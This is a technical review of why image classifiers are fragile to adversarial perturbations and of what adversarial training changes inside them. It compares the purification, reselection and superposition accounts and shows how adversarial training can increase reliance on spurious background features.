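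In experiments on synthetic data with ten clusters, averaging still occurred when the number of training examples was raised from 1,000 to 50,000, and when some cluster centres were more than twice as long as others. It required a small learning rate and small initial weights, which practical training does not always use. Adversarial training also separated the clusters, but it did so less completely than training on cluster labels did, and the resulting network was slightly less robust.

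Finer labels can also reduce clean accuracy. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) compared fine and broad labels on tasks with two broad classes of four subclasses each. Fine labels improved clean accuracy only when the dataset was small. With more data, training directly on the broad classes worked better. Larger networks benefited more from fine labels than smaller ones did.

Min and Vidal propose a remedy that needs no extra labels. They raise the ReLU's output to a power p and divide it by the length of the neuron's weight vector, raised to the power p − 1. This weakens a neuron's response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights, so a neuron that sits between several centres responds weakly to all of them. They conjecture that, with p of at least 3 but not too large, training gives each neuron a single centre. In experiments on real datasets, shallow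 networks with this activation were much more robust than ReLU networks. Both kinds of network learned from data with the same correlations, so those correlations cannot be the sole cause of the fragility.

Whether finer labels help against spurious features is less clear. In Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet tests, finer classes helped only slightly against misleading backgrounds. They should help much more in the example with 200 species, where a neuron for one species would keep that species' pattern at full strength and the water at only 0.1. Averaging therefore probably explains little of the reliance on backgrounds in the ImageNet tests, unless the finer classes also had characteristic backgrounds of their own.

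### Telling the two apart in a real network

Experimenters could test the two readings on a dataset such as Waterbirds, where they know which images break the correlation. The readings predict different results:

| **Measurement** | **If the fragile part is spurious** | **If it is only dense** |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on data with a balanced background | The fragile direction shrinks | The fragile direction remains |
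| Remove the fragile direction from the weights | Robust accuracy and worst-group accuracy both rise | Robust accuracy rises, worst-group accuracy barely changes |
| Train a new network to learn only from the perturbations | It does much better on birds with the usual background | It does about equally well on both backgrounds |
| Switch off the neurons that respond to the background | The network becomes harder to attack | The network remains about as easy to attack |

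The first measurement has a basis in theory. Deng and colleagues proved that if the spurious feature agrees with the label in exactly half of the examples, its average gradient is zero from the start of training. In the illustration with 10,000 features, the average product of the added coordinate with the label would fall from 0.086 to zero, while the average for each true feature would stay at 0.00008, so the dense mixture of true features would form as before. This test is limited because researchers can balance only the attributes they know about, and a fragile direction that remains might still come from some other bias.

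Removing the fragile direction is the most direct test of whether it matters for new data, but removing it without also damaging the useful features is difficult. Training the network further on attacked images would not isolate the direction's effect, because it could also change which features the network uses.

The third measurement adapts the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. An attacker would use a network trained on the biased data to perturb images in which the bird, the background and the new label are all unrelated. A second network trained on these perturbed images could learn about birds or backgrounds only from the perturbations. As Goh's leakage test showed, some of what it learned might come from slight changes to robust features, so the experimenters would have to measure that share separately.

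The fourth depends on whether networks keep core and spurious features in different neurons. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that small networks trained on artificial tasks do. Some neurons had large weights on the spurious coordinates throughout training, and the core feature was learned by neurons whose weights on those coordinates did not spike early. A four-layer network showed the same division, and core neurons in one layer took their input mainly from core neurons in the layer below. LaBonte and Muthukumar also found preliminary evidence of separate groups of neurons in their XOR model. The division may be less clear with photographs, since Le and colleagues saw single neurons that responded to both kinds of feature.

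Some fragility may fit neither explanation. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) traces it to overlap between features that share too few dimensions. An attack that exploits this overlap could still work with a balanced background and leave worst-group accuracy unchanged, just as a dense mixture would. To distinguish overlap from a dense mixture, one would have to vary the number of dimensions available to the network while keeping the data the same.

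## What does adversarial training change inside the network?

An adversarially trained network withstands small perturbations that fool almost any cleanly trained one, so its weights must differ in some way. Researchers have explained the difference in three ways. In the purification account, clean training already learns the right features, and adversarial training only removes slight contamination from them. In the reselection account, clean training mostly learns fragile features, and adversarial training makes the network learn more robust ones instead. In the superposition account, clean training packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, and adversarial training reduces the crowding.

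| | **Purification** | **Reselection** | **Less superposition** |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a clean network fragile | A faint mixture of all the features in every neuron | Weak features that occur all over the image | Overlap between features that share dimensions |
| What adversarial training does | Removes the mixture | Halts the weak features and strengthens the strong ones | Represents fewer features, or makes them overlap less |
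| What happens to a clean network's neurons if training continues on attacked images | They barely turn | Many turn towards other features | Some features vanish from the layer |

### Purification: a small change with a large effect

In the sparse coding model of *Feature Purification*, clean training leaves each neuron with one useful feature and a dense mixture of all the others. Theorem 5.3 describes what happens if training then continues on attacked inputs, within an ℓ2 budget τ of up to slightly less than 1/√k, where k is the number of active features. No classifier could withstand much more, because a perturbation of length 1/√k, spread over the active features, can overturn their sum. After slightly more than k²/η further steps at learning rate η, the network very probably has three properties when the number of features d is large:

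- Its accuracy against the attack used in training is nearly perfect.
- If that attack is the fast gradient method, its robust accuracy is nearly perfect too, so it withstands every perturbation within the budget, however an attacker finds it.
- Its weights have barely moved: Σᵢ‖wᵢ′ − wᵢ‖² = o(1)·Σᵢ‖wᵢ‖², where wᵢ and wᵢ′ are the weights of neuron i before and after adversarial training.

The fast gradient method takes only one gradient step, here of length τ. The earlier example, with 10,000 features of which 27 are active in each input, shows why one step can be enough. The gradient is the sum of the weights of the 27 active neurons. The neurons' own features point in different directions, so their sum has length 5.2, while their mixtures all point the same way and have a sum of length 7.3. The attack therefore moves the input mostly along the dense direction Mw*.

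With a budget of 0.1, the attack shifts the input's dot product with Mw*, which is typically about 1, by about 8 against the correct label. Training on the attacked input therefore pushes the mixture down about seven times as hard as clean training pushed it up. By this rough calculation, which gives all examples equal influence, the push stops when the mixture has shrunk to a thirtieth of its size, because the attack then points mainly along the active features. The neuron's own feature survives because its average product with the label is about 0.03 when the neuron is on, and the attack reduces this by less than 0.02.

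Removing the whole mixture would reduce a neuron's squared length by about 7% and rotate its weight vector by about 15 degrees. The mixture's squared length is about k²/d, which tends to zero in the theorem's limit because k is much smaller than √d. With k = 90 active features instead of 27, the mixture would make up 44% of the neuron's squared length, so removing it would no longer be a small change.

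Under the theorem, training against almost any attack, even a poor one, gives near-perfect accuracy against that attack. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a network trained against a poor attack might keep some of its mixture, so the theorem cannot determine the final weights exactly. A companion theorem covers the ℓ∞ norm, where clean training fails at budgets of about 1/k² and adversarial training succeeds up to about 1/k^1.75, which is larger by a factor of about k^0.25.

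### Comparing neurons before and after

To look for purification in real networks, Allen-Zhu and Li compare weight vectors by the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

θ(w, w′) = |w·w′| / (‖w‖·‖w′‖)

The absolute cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. For most neurons, the feature purification hypothesis predicts a low similarity (for example, at most 0.2) between the random initial weights and those of either trained network, and a high similarity (for example, at least 0.8) between the clean and the adversarially trained weights. "Feature Purification: How Adversarial Training Performs Robust Deep Learning" reports that two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-34, follow this pattern on CIFAR-10. A similarity of 0.8 is far above chance, since each first-layer filter in the paper's AlexNet has 363 weights and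 two random vectors of that size would typically score about 0.04.

In the ResNet-34 comparison, a modest rotation of the weights accompanied a large gain in robustness. The clean networks had a robust accuracy of 0% and a clean accuracy above 80%, while the adversarially trained networks had a robust accuracy above 42% and a clean accuracy above 65%.

One experiment tested ResNet-34 one layer at a time. The whole network was first trained adversarially for 50 epochs, or passes over the data. The layers before the chosen one were then frozen, and the rest were reset to random weights, trained on clean data for 50 epochs and then trained adversarially. Clean training of the later layers brought robust accuracy down to 0%, even though the frozen layers were robust. Fragility can therefore enter at many depths, and robust early layers do not prevent it.

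The similarity scores depend on when the last stage ended. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped it as soon as clean and robust accuracy matched those of the first stage, usually before 50 epochs. They explain that with longer training, weight decay would let individual neurons change too much, and two neurons could even swap positions. A swap would lower the score but would not change what the network had learned. A neuron that drifted to a new feature would also lower the score, and the two cases can be distinguished only by matching up the neurons before comparing them. Even with a cosine of 0.8, 36% of the new weights' squared length is at right angles to the old weights, which leaves plenty of room for new content.

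### Does the change look small only because training started clean?

Practitioners usually start adversarial training from random weights, which Theorem 5.3 does not cover. Allen-Zhu and Li compared both starting points with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives robust accuracy first and clean accuracy in brackets:

| **Training** | **ℓ∞, 4 levels** | **ℓ∞, 8 levels** | **ℓ2, distance 1, with added noise** |
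|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0% (93.9%) | 0.0% (93.9%) | 0.0% (93.9%) |
| Adversarial, from random weights | 61.4% (82.3%) | 45.7% (71.6%) | 42.3% (64.3%) |
| Adversarial, from clean-trained weights | 61.9% (83.9%) | 46.0% (73.7%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

Accuracy hardly depends on whether adversarial training starts from a clean network or from scratch, so the clean start is a reasonable simplification, though two equally accurate networks can have different features. The claim that the weights change only slightly depends almost entirely on the clean start, because a network trained adversarially from scratch has no earlier clean neurons to compare. Comparing it with a separately trained clean network is difficult, since neurons can be arranged in many ways that compute the same function. Allen-Zhu and Li expect that adversarial training from scratch avoids learning the mixtures, but they did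 not prove this.

The clean accuracies are harder to reconcile with purification. In the theory, the mixture contributes almost nothing on clean inputs, so removing it should barely change clean accuracy. ResNet-34's clean accuracy fell by between 10 and 28 points when adversarial training started from clean-trained weights. The random noise in the ℓ2 attack may explain part of the largest loss, but training against the ℓ∞ attacks also lowered clean accuracy by 10 and 20 points, so adversarial training evidently removed something the network was using.

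Other measurements support the idea that the fragile part is dense. Allen-Zhu and Li rebuilt images, and then adversarial perturbations, from as few of a robust network's features as possible. The robust AlexNet's first-layer features could rebuild images with about 4% of them active on average. Perturbations against robust networks took fewer features to rebuild than perturbations against clean ones, and looked more like real images. Adversarial training should have this effect if it removes a dense mixture, but weak features scattered over the whole image would probably also make perturbations look dense.

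### Reselection: strong, rare features against weak, common ones

Scattered weak features are the starting point of a different theory. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, model an image as a set of patches. Each class y has a robust feature u_y and a non-robust feature v_y, all at right angles to one another. Each patch contains one of the two, plus random noise ξ:

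x_p = α_p·u_y + ξ_p  or  x_p = β_p·v_y + ξ_p

The robust features are much stronger than the non-robust ones, so every α is much larger than every β. But the non-robust features are so much more common that the sum of β^τ over their patches is much larger than the sum of α^τ over the robust patches, for a constant τ assumed to be at least 3. Li and Li compare the robust features to a cat's ears, which fill only a few patches, and the non-robust ones to texture blended into the background. The attacker's ℓ∞ budget ε is about as large as β, which is enough to replace a non-robust feature with that of another class but not enough to change a robust one much.

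A network can classify clean images almost perfectly using only the u features or only the v features, but only the first solution is robust. Training therefore determines which of the two the network learns.

The network is a small convolutional one, which applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the responses. Its activation function cubes small inputs and is linear for large ones. Let A be a filter's weight on the robust feature and B its weight on the non-robust one. Early in clean training, each step increases them by amounts proportional to

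A²·Σα³ and B²·Σβ³

where the sums run over the patches that contain each feature. In Li and Li's simulation, every image has one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. The non-robust weight takes off first. The loss then falls towards zero, and with it the gradient that could have taught the network the robust feature.

Theorem 4.3 makes this precise for clean training from random initialization. The trained network classifies new images almost perfectly, even with their robust features deleted, but its robust accuracy is nearly zero. One successful perturbation leaves the robust patches unchanged and, in every other patch, replaces the true class's non-robust feature with that of a random wrong class. This perturbation doesn't require any knowledge of the network's weights.

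Theorem 4.4 covers adversarial training, also from a random initialization. The trained network correctly classifies every training image under every perturbation within the budget, and its robust accuracy on new images is nearly perfect. It can also classify images with all the non-robust features removed.

The proof of Theorem 4.4 divides training into two phases. The training attack is one gradient step whose size depends on the network's weights. The weights are tiny at first, so the attack has little effect and the network starts to learn the non-robust features, just as in clean training. Once the weights are large enough, the attack erases the non-robust features and their growth stops. The robust features keep growing because the attack can remove at most a share ε/α of them, where α is the feature's strength. In the simulation, ε is 1.2 and α is 2, so the attack removes 60% of a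 robust feature. The feature's growth term falls from 8 to 8 × 0.4³, or about 0.5, while the non-robust term falls to zero. The second phase began at around step 150 of 1,000. Until then, the network had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

In this proof, then, adversarial training suppresses the non-robust features by stopping their growth. The network keeps what it learned about them in the first phase, while the robust features grow to outweigh it.

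Li and Li looked for the same pattern in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they filtered the images through a cleanly trained network and through an adversarially trained one. They then tracked new networks' accuracy on both filtered versions during training. Clean training mainly raised accuracy on the version from the cleanly trained network, while adversarial training raised accuracy on the version from the adversarially trained network and held it back on the other version.

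This support is weaker than it appears. The experiment defines non-robust features as whatever a clean network responds to, so it mainly confirms that networks trained the same way respond to similar things. It does not show that the features in one version are strong and rare while those in the other are weak and common.

The patch model has since become a common tool. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns from a robust teacher. The teacher's guidance can harm the features the student learns, which would explain why some very robust teachers fail to make their students more robust.

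### Why the two proofs disagree

Allen-Zhu and Li write that adversarial training will "neither learn new, robust features nor remove existing, non-robust features". In the patch model, however, adversarial training has to learn robust features, because clean training leaves the weights on them close to zero. Yuanzhi Li co-wrote both papers, whose conclusions differ because they are based on different assumptions about the data.

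In the sparse coding model, the label depends on all the features together, and each active one is strong enough to withstand the attack. A network must learn these features to classify clean data well, so the mixture is the only fragile part left for adversarial training to remove. In the patch model, the weak features are enough to classify clean data, and a network that learns them gains almost nothing from the strong ones. Purification therefore requires robust features that the network cannot do without on clean data, while reselection requires fragile features that can replace the robust ones.

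The starting points also differ, but they matter less. Even if adversarial training began from Li and Li's clean network, it would have to build the robust features from almost nothing, and the filters would rotate by nearly 90 degrees. Comparing the weights before and after adversarial training is therefore a fair way to decide between the accounts. The reported similarity of 0.8 favours purification, though matching up the neurons and running adversarial training to completion would make the test more convincing.

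The drop in clean accuracy favours reselection, but not decisively. Theorem 4.4 also predicts near-perfect clean accuracy, because the robust features in the patch model are sufficient for classification. They may not be sufficient in photographs, where giving up fragile features would then reduce accuracy. A real network could well do some of both, with neurons that keep their main feature but lose a fragile secondary feature that was more useful than a dense mixture.

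### Superposition: fewer features in the same space

The third account concerns how features share a layer. If a layer represents features as directions that are not all at right angles, reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ·(fᵢ·fⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and fᵢ its direction, scaled to length 1. The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly and choose the signs so that the effects add up. A dense mixture does its damage by the same arithmetic, although there the features themselves need not overlap.

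Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features, each a single number, into 20 hidden values and then restore them. A network learns a direction of length about 1 for each feature it represents, so dividing the sum of the squared weights by 20 gives the number of features per dimension. Making the features active less often led the networks to represent more of them and made the networks easier to attack with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input.

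Gorton and Lewis then trained similar networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks represented fewer features per dimension for the same data. In one pair of networks that they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the one trained only on clean inputs. But the number of features did not fully explain robustness. Robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, and fragility dipped when networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements are more vulnerable than others.

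### Which features disappear?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi used the same kind of network to test which features adversarial training drops. He multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. He counted a feature as dropped if its direction in the trained network was shorter than 0.01. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, including the two at which clean training dropped none.

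The match is exact, but the test was easy. The planted features differ thirtyfold in size, and the attack was a tenth as long as the average input. The published recipe for the data implies an attack about 1 to 1.4 units long, which is five to seven times the largest value a weak feature can take. The weak features also matter little to the error: when features are active 12% of the time, ignoring all 70 weak features adds less than a tenth as much error as ignoring one strong feature. The experiment shows that adversarial training drops features much smaller than the attack, but it cannot show what happens to features of intermediate size or to small features that matter a great deal for the task.

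The networks are also trained to reproduce their input, without labels. The definition of a non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues requires it to predict the label, so no feature in these networks can meet it. Elimadi describes the planted features as an approximation.

His claim that the dropped features were the ones that interfered most has a further problem. The printed formula computes interference from WWᵀ, where W is the 20 × 100 weight matrix. That product is 20 × 20 and compares hidden units with each other, while comparing features requires WᵀW, which is 100 × 100. This may be only a misprint, since the text refers to comparing columns. Even with the right matrix, the directions of the dropped features would mean little, because the features are shorter than 0.01 and could be mostly leftover noise. The count of 70 is unaffected because it uses only the lengths.

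If Elimadi is right, the superposition account is partly a version of reselection. Adversarial training discards fragile features, which leaves the layer with fewer features to represent. A drop in superposition after adversarial training would then not be evidence that superposition caused the fragility.

### Measuring superposition in real networks

Nobody can count the features in an image classifier directly, so Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder is another network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each of the classifier's activations from a few of them. With 8, 16 or 32 directions allowed at a time, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition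 and say they have no other hypothesis for the cause.

One alternative is that adversarial training reduces the number of features active at a time. Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions and each image activates 30 features, all at right angles to one another. An autoencoder that uses only eight dictionary entries per image could not reconstruct the activations well, even though the features don't overlap. If adversarial training cut the number of active features to eight, the loss would fall sharply while superposition stayed at zero. The autoencoder's loss is therefore a proxy for both how many features are active and how much they overlap, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their proxies may not capture everything.

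They also counted how many dictionary entries clean and attacked images activate. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 on average and images attacked with PGD activated 351. An attack that works through interference should activate more entries, but so should an attack along any dense direction. Images attacked with the one-step fast gradient sign method activated only 128.

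Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features" by how evenly the activity is spread over the dictionary. If pᵢ is entry i's share of the total activity, the count is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ)

F equals 50 if 50 entries share the activity equally, and is close to 1 if one entry has nearly all of it. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the level of superposition. In toy models with known features, the measured level correlated with the true level at 0.94.

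When the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, adversarial training increased the number of effective features and made the network more robust. When the task was harder or the network was smaller, it reduced the number of effective features. Bereska and colleagues found this pattern across several architectures, including ResNet-18, and on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. They conclude that this contradicts the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability.

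The two sets of results may be compatible, because Gorton and Lewis may have tested only cases where capacity is scarce. Fitting 100 features into 20 dimensions leaves little spare capacity, and sorting ImageNet into 1,000 classes is hard for a ResNet-18. An increase in features per neuron when capacity is ample also fits the theory of feature averaging, in which a robust network separates features that a normally trained one blends. Still, if a network can become more robust while its features per neuron increase, the amount of superposition cannot be the main thing adversarial training changes.

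### Does crowding make adversarial examples bugs?

In a 2023 online discussion, participants disagreed about what superposition implies for the debate between Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran over whether adversarial examples exploit real features. One participant argued that most do, and that networks that learn more features give an attacker more to exploit, so superposition could correlate with fragility without causing it. This participant also cited experiments in which deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones, although narrow layers should have more superposition.

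Davies replied that two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. He thought toy-model results made it plausible that adversarial examples are both very common and bugs. The first participant answered that a thinner layer must pack more into each neuron to hold the same amount of information about an image. That is true but doesn't settle the disagreement, because each layer of a deep network may hold less information than a layer of a shallow one.

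They also discussed the measure of features per dimension. In many networks, multiplying a layer's weights by ten changes no classifications but raises the measure a hundredfold. Another participant pointed out that the toy networks use the same weights to compress and restore their inputs, which fixes the scale of the weights. The measure therefore works in the toy networks but not in ordinary classifiers.

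A later experiment varied the crowding directly. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues gave each class its own block of input numbers, and the correct label was the class with the largest total. A linear network had to pass this information through a layer with m dimensions. For an attack that moves the answer from class j to class k, they proved that the most efficient perturbation follows

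Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where Wₑ maps the input to the narrow layer and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads off the two classes. PGD attacks closely matched this formula, with an average cosine of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at all. With the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes rose.

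In this task, the researchers recomputed the true label after every perturbation, so an attack could not succeed by adding genuine evidence for another class. Every successful attack was therefore a bug, and these attacks occurred only with crowding. This answers the objection about extra features, at least for a task with no non-robust features. Such bugs can also transfer between networks. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced all the networks into the same arrangement.

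Results for image classifiers were more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, another common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlap between classes to predict how an attack would shift the scores of classes it did not target. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10. Attacks still succeeded against the network with the 10-dimensional layer, so overlap between classes in that layer explains little of the network's vulnerability, though features might overlap in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and they leave the effect of adversarial training on the arrangement of features to future work.

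### A robust feature can be the wrong one

In all three accounts, whether adversarial training keeps a feature depends on how strong the feature is relative to the attack. In the sparse coding model, active features are stronger than the perturbation, and the traces in the mixture are far weaker than it. In the patch model, α is well above the budget and β is not. In Elimadi's networks, the strong features reach 6 and the weak ones 0.2, with the attack in between. None of these comparisons depends on whether a feature determines the label or merely accompanies it.

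The experiments do not test it either. The sparse coding model has no spurious features, and the compression networks have no labels. The image experiments used standard datasets and did not remove any correlation between background and class.

Li and Li's theorem comes closest to answering the question because it identifies which features a classifier ends up using. But the robust feature u_y is only a strong pattern that appears in images of class y, both in training and in testing. The proof is the same whether that pattern is a cat's ears or the sofa that the cats in the dataset happen to lie on. A network would therefore fully satisfy Theorem 4.4 even if it stopped using fur texture, which is fragile but belongs to the cat, and relied on sofas instead.

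## When does adversarial training increase reliance on spurious features?

Moayeri and colleagues showed that adversarial training can make even a linear model rely on spurious features that it would otherwise ignore completely. How much the model relies on them depends on the norm that limits the attacker and on the size of the spurious feature.

### A linear model with core and spurious inputs

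The model predicts a number instead of a class. Each input x is a list of numbers from a Gaussian distribution, and the covariance matrix Σ records how strongly these numbers vary together. The number to predict is

Y = ⟨x, θ*⟩ + W

where θ* holds the true weights and W is random noise with standard deviation σ_w. The true weights are zero on the spurious inputs, although these correlate with the core ones.

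The clean loss is the average squared error, which is smallest at θ = θ*. With unlimited data, clean training therefore gives the spurious inputs no weight at all. Theorem 1 states the loss under attack, for any weights θ and budget ε:

L(θ) = (1 − 2/π)·σ² + (√(2/π)·σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Here σ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + σ_w² is the clean loss, and ‖θ‖_q depends on the attacker's norm. It is the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attacker, the Euclidean length of θ for an ℓ2 attacker, and the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attacker, which has a limit on the sum of all absolute changes to the input.

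A perturbation δ changes the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩, which has a maximum size of ε‖θ‖_q. The attacker chooses the sign that increases the error, so the worst squared error on an input is (|error| + ε‖θ‖_q)². The clean error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so its average absolute value is √(2/π)·σ, or about 0.80σ. Expanding the square and averaging gives the formula. The formula is convex in θ, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

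Adversarial training thus trades accuracy against a small ‖θ‖_q. Suppose a spurious input is nearly a copy of a core input. Replacing a weight of 1 on the core input with 0.5 on each barely changes the predictions, but it can change what the attacker achieves:

- An ℓ1 attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the largest weight. That weight has halved, so the damage halves too.
- An ℓ2 attacker has to divide the budget between the two inputs, and the damage falls to 71%.
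- An ℓ∞ attacker can change both inputs by the full ε, so the damage stays the same.

Moayeri and colleagues describe this as a game. If the model uses only core inputs, the attacker needs to perturb only those, which leaves the spurious inputs clean and therefore more useful to the model. Ordinary statistics has a parallel in ridge regression, which penalises the length of the weight vector and tends to share weight among correlated inputs, and the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and tends to pick one input.

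### Two features, worked through

Take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Y equals the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the budget is ε = 0.5. One predictor gives the core feature a weight of 1 and ignores the spurious one. The other splits the weight evenly, with 0.5 on each. Their losses are:

| **Attacker** | **Core only** | **Even split** |
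|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| ℓ1 | 0.340 | 0.220 |
| ℓ2 | 0.340 | 0.323 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.340 | 0.505 |
| ℓ∞, spurious feature three times as large | 0.340 | 0.301 |

Without an attacker, the split predicts worse than the core-only predictor. Under an ℓ2 attack, it predicts better because its weight vector is shorter, with a length of 0.71. Under an ℓ∞ attack, it predicts worse because the two have the same sum of absolute weights and the split has a larger clean error.

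In the last row, the spurious feature is three times as large and its weight is a third of what it was, so predictions on clean data stay the same. But the sum of the absolute weights falls from 1 to 0.67, and the split performs better under attack. The attacker can still move the feature by only 0.5, a much smaller part of its usual range than before. A feature's scale therefore matters under the ℓ∞ norm even when it does not affect clean predictions.

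Neither predictor is the best available. Under an ℓ2 attack, minimising the formula over all weights gives about 0.69 on the core feature and 0.25 on the spurious one, with a loss of 0.264. The lowest loss for a core-only predictor is 0.322, reached by shrinking its weight to 0.93. Under an ℓ∞ attack, that shrunken core-only predictor has the lowest loss of any predictor. If the spurious feature is three times as large, the best predictor under an ℓ∞ attack uses both features, with weights of about 0.60 on the core feature and 0.11 on the spurious one.

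On clean data, the best ℓ2 predictor has an average squared error of 0.03, which rises to 0.17 if the correlation disappears and to 0.31 if it reverses to −0.9. A predictor with a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one has an error of 0.01 in all three cases.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern numerically with two core and three spurious inputs. They measured reliance as the spurious inputs' share of the total squared weight. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, this share rose with the attack budget. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model relied on the spurious inputs only after the researchers scaled them up. In further tests with ℓ1 attacks, the share levelled off at the fraction of inputs that were spurious, because these attacks penalise the largest weight, which favours equal weights. With 4 core inputs out of 10, for example, 60% of the squared weight would be on spurious ones.

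They then changed the correlations at random and compared these models with others they had trained adversarially on the core inputs alone. The models with access to all inputs always lost more accuracy, although some had started with a lower loss than the core-only models.

The theorem assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, as a bird and its background roughly are. It does not cover features that occupy the same pixels, such as a bird's colour and shape. It also concerns the average loss over the whole distribution, so it leaves out the effects of a limited training set.

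### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues looked for the effect in real classifiers, using twenty networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. The networks had two architectures, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each trained at five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5 to 8 brightness levels. Cleanly trained networks of the same architectures served as baselines.

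Moayeri and colleagues tested networks on two sets of shifted images, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with added blur, noise and similar corruptions, which degrade the object and the background together but leave the link between them intact. ObjectNet, which shares 113 classes with ImageNet, contains photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. For each network, the researchers divided accuracy on the shifted images by accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was about the same for all networks on ImageNet-C but lower for the adversarially trained ones on ObjectNet. They concluded that adversarial training harms performance on shifted data specifically when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

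The comparison needs some correction for clean accuracy, because adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1% with the largest ℓ2 budget and to 54.5% with the largest ℓ∞ budget. Dividing ObjectNet accuracy by ImageNet accuracy corrects for this fully only if the two normally fall in proportion. If every network instead scored 30 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, the ratio would be 0.61 for a network with 76% ImageNet accuracy and 0.46 for one with 56%, even if both used the same features. ObjectNet also changes more than backgrounds, so some of the loss could come from other differences, such as chairs lying on their side.

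Another test measured reliance on the object directly by adding noise to either the object or the background and comparing the drops in accuracy, adjusted for each network's general sensitivity to noise. A larger drop from noise on the object indicates that the network relies mainly on the object. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, relative sensitivity to the object fell as the perturbation budget grew, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it fell for ℓ2 training but not consistently for ℓ∞ training.

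Moayeri and colleagues suggest that scale explains the difference. With ten very different classes, only a large change can make one class's background look like another's. With 1,000 classes, many backgrounds are similar and a small change may be enough, so the spurious features are effectively smaller. This fits the theory, but it is a conjecture, since they did not measure the scale of any background. Noise is also an imperfect probe because it destroys fine detail. A robust network that has stopped using an object's fine detail would seem less sensitive to that object for this reason alone.

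### Backgrounds in ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds

ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, which paste objects onto new backgrounds, give a cleaner test. For ImageNet-9, the background gap is the accuracy lost when the new background comes from a random class instead of the correct one. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap than the clean baseline. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the background came from a random class, compared with 9.7% for the clean ResNet-50.

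Here the robust networks have lower clean accuracy, so they have less accuracy to lose. This biases the comparison against the finding, at least when the gap is measured in percentage points, so the result for ℓ2 training is fairly convincing. The result for ℓ∞ training, five out of ten, shows no clear effect in either direction.

On Waterbirds, the researchers compared accuracy on birds shown against their usual background with accuracy on birds shown against the other background. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap than the clean baseline. On both datasets, the gaps grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget, which suggests that adversarial training contributed to them.

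In the Waterbirds experiment, Moayeri and colleagues kept the networks robust by freezing all the layers except the last, and trained only a new last layer on the Waterbirds images. The networks had therefore learned their features from ImageNet, not Waterbirds. The larger gaps show that these features made the background relatively easy to use, or the bird relatively hard to use. A network that is worse at telling ImageNet's many kinds of birds apart would probably have the second problem. The experiment does not show whether adversarial training on a biased dataset makes a network learn more of that dataset's bias. Testing that would require adversarial training of whole networks on Waterbirds.

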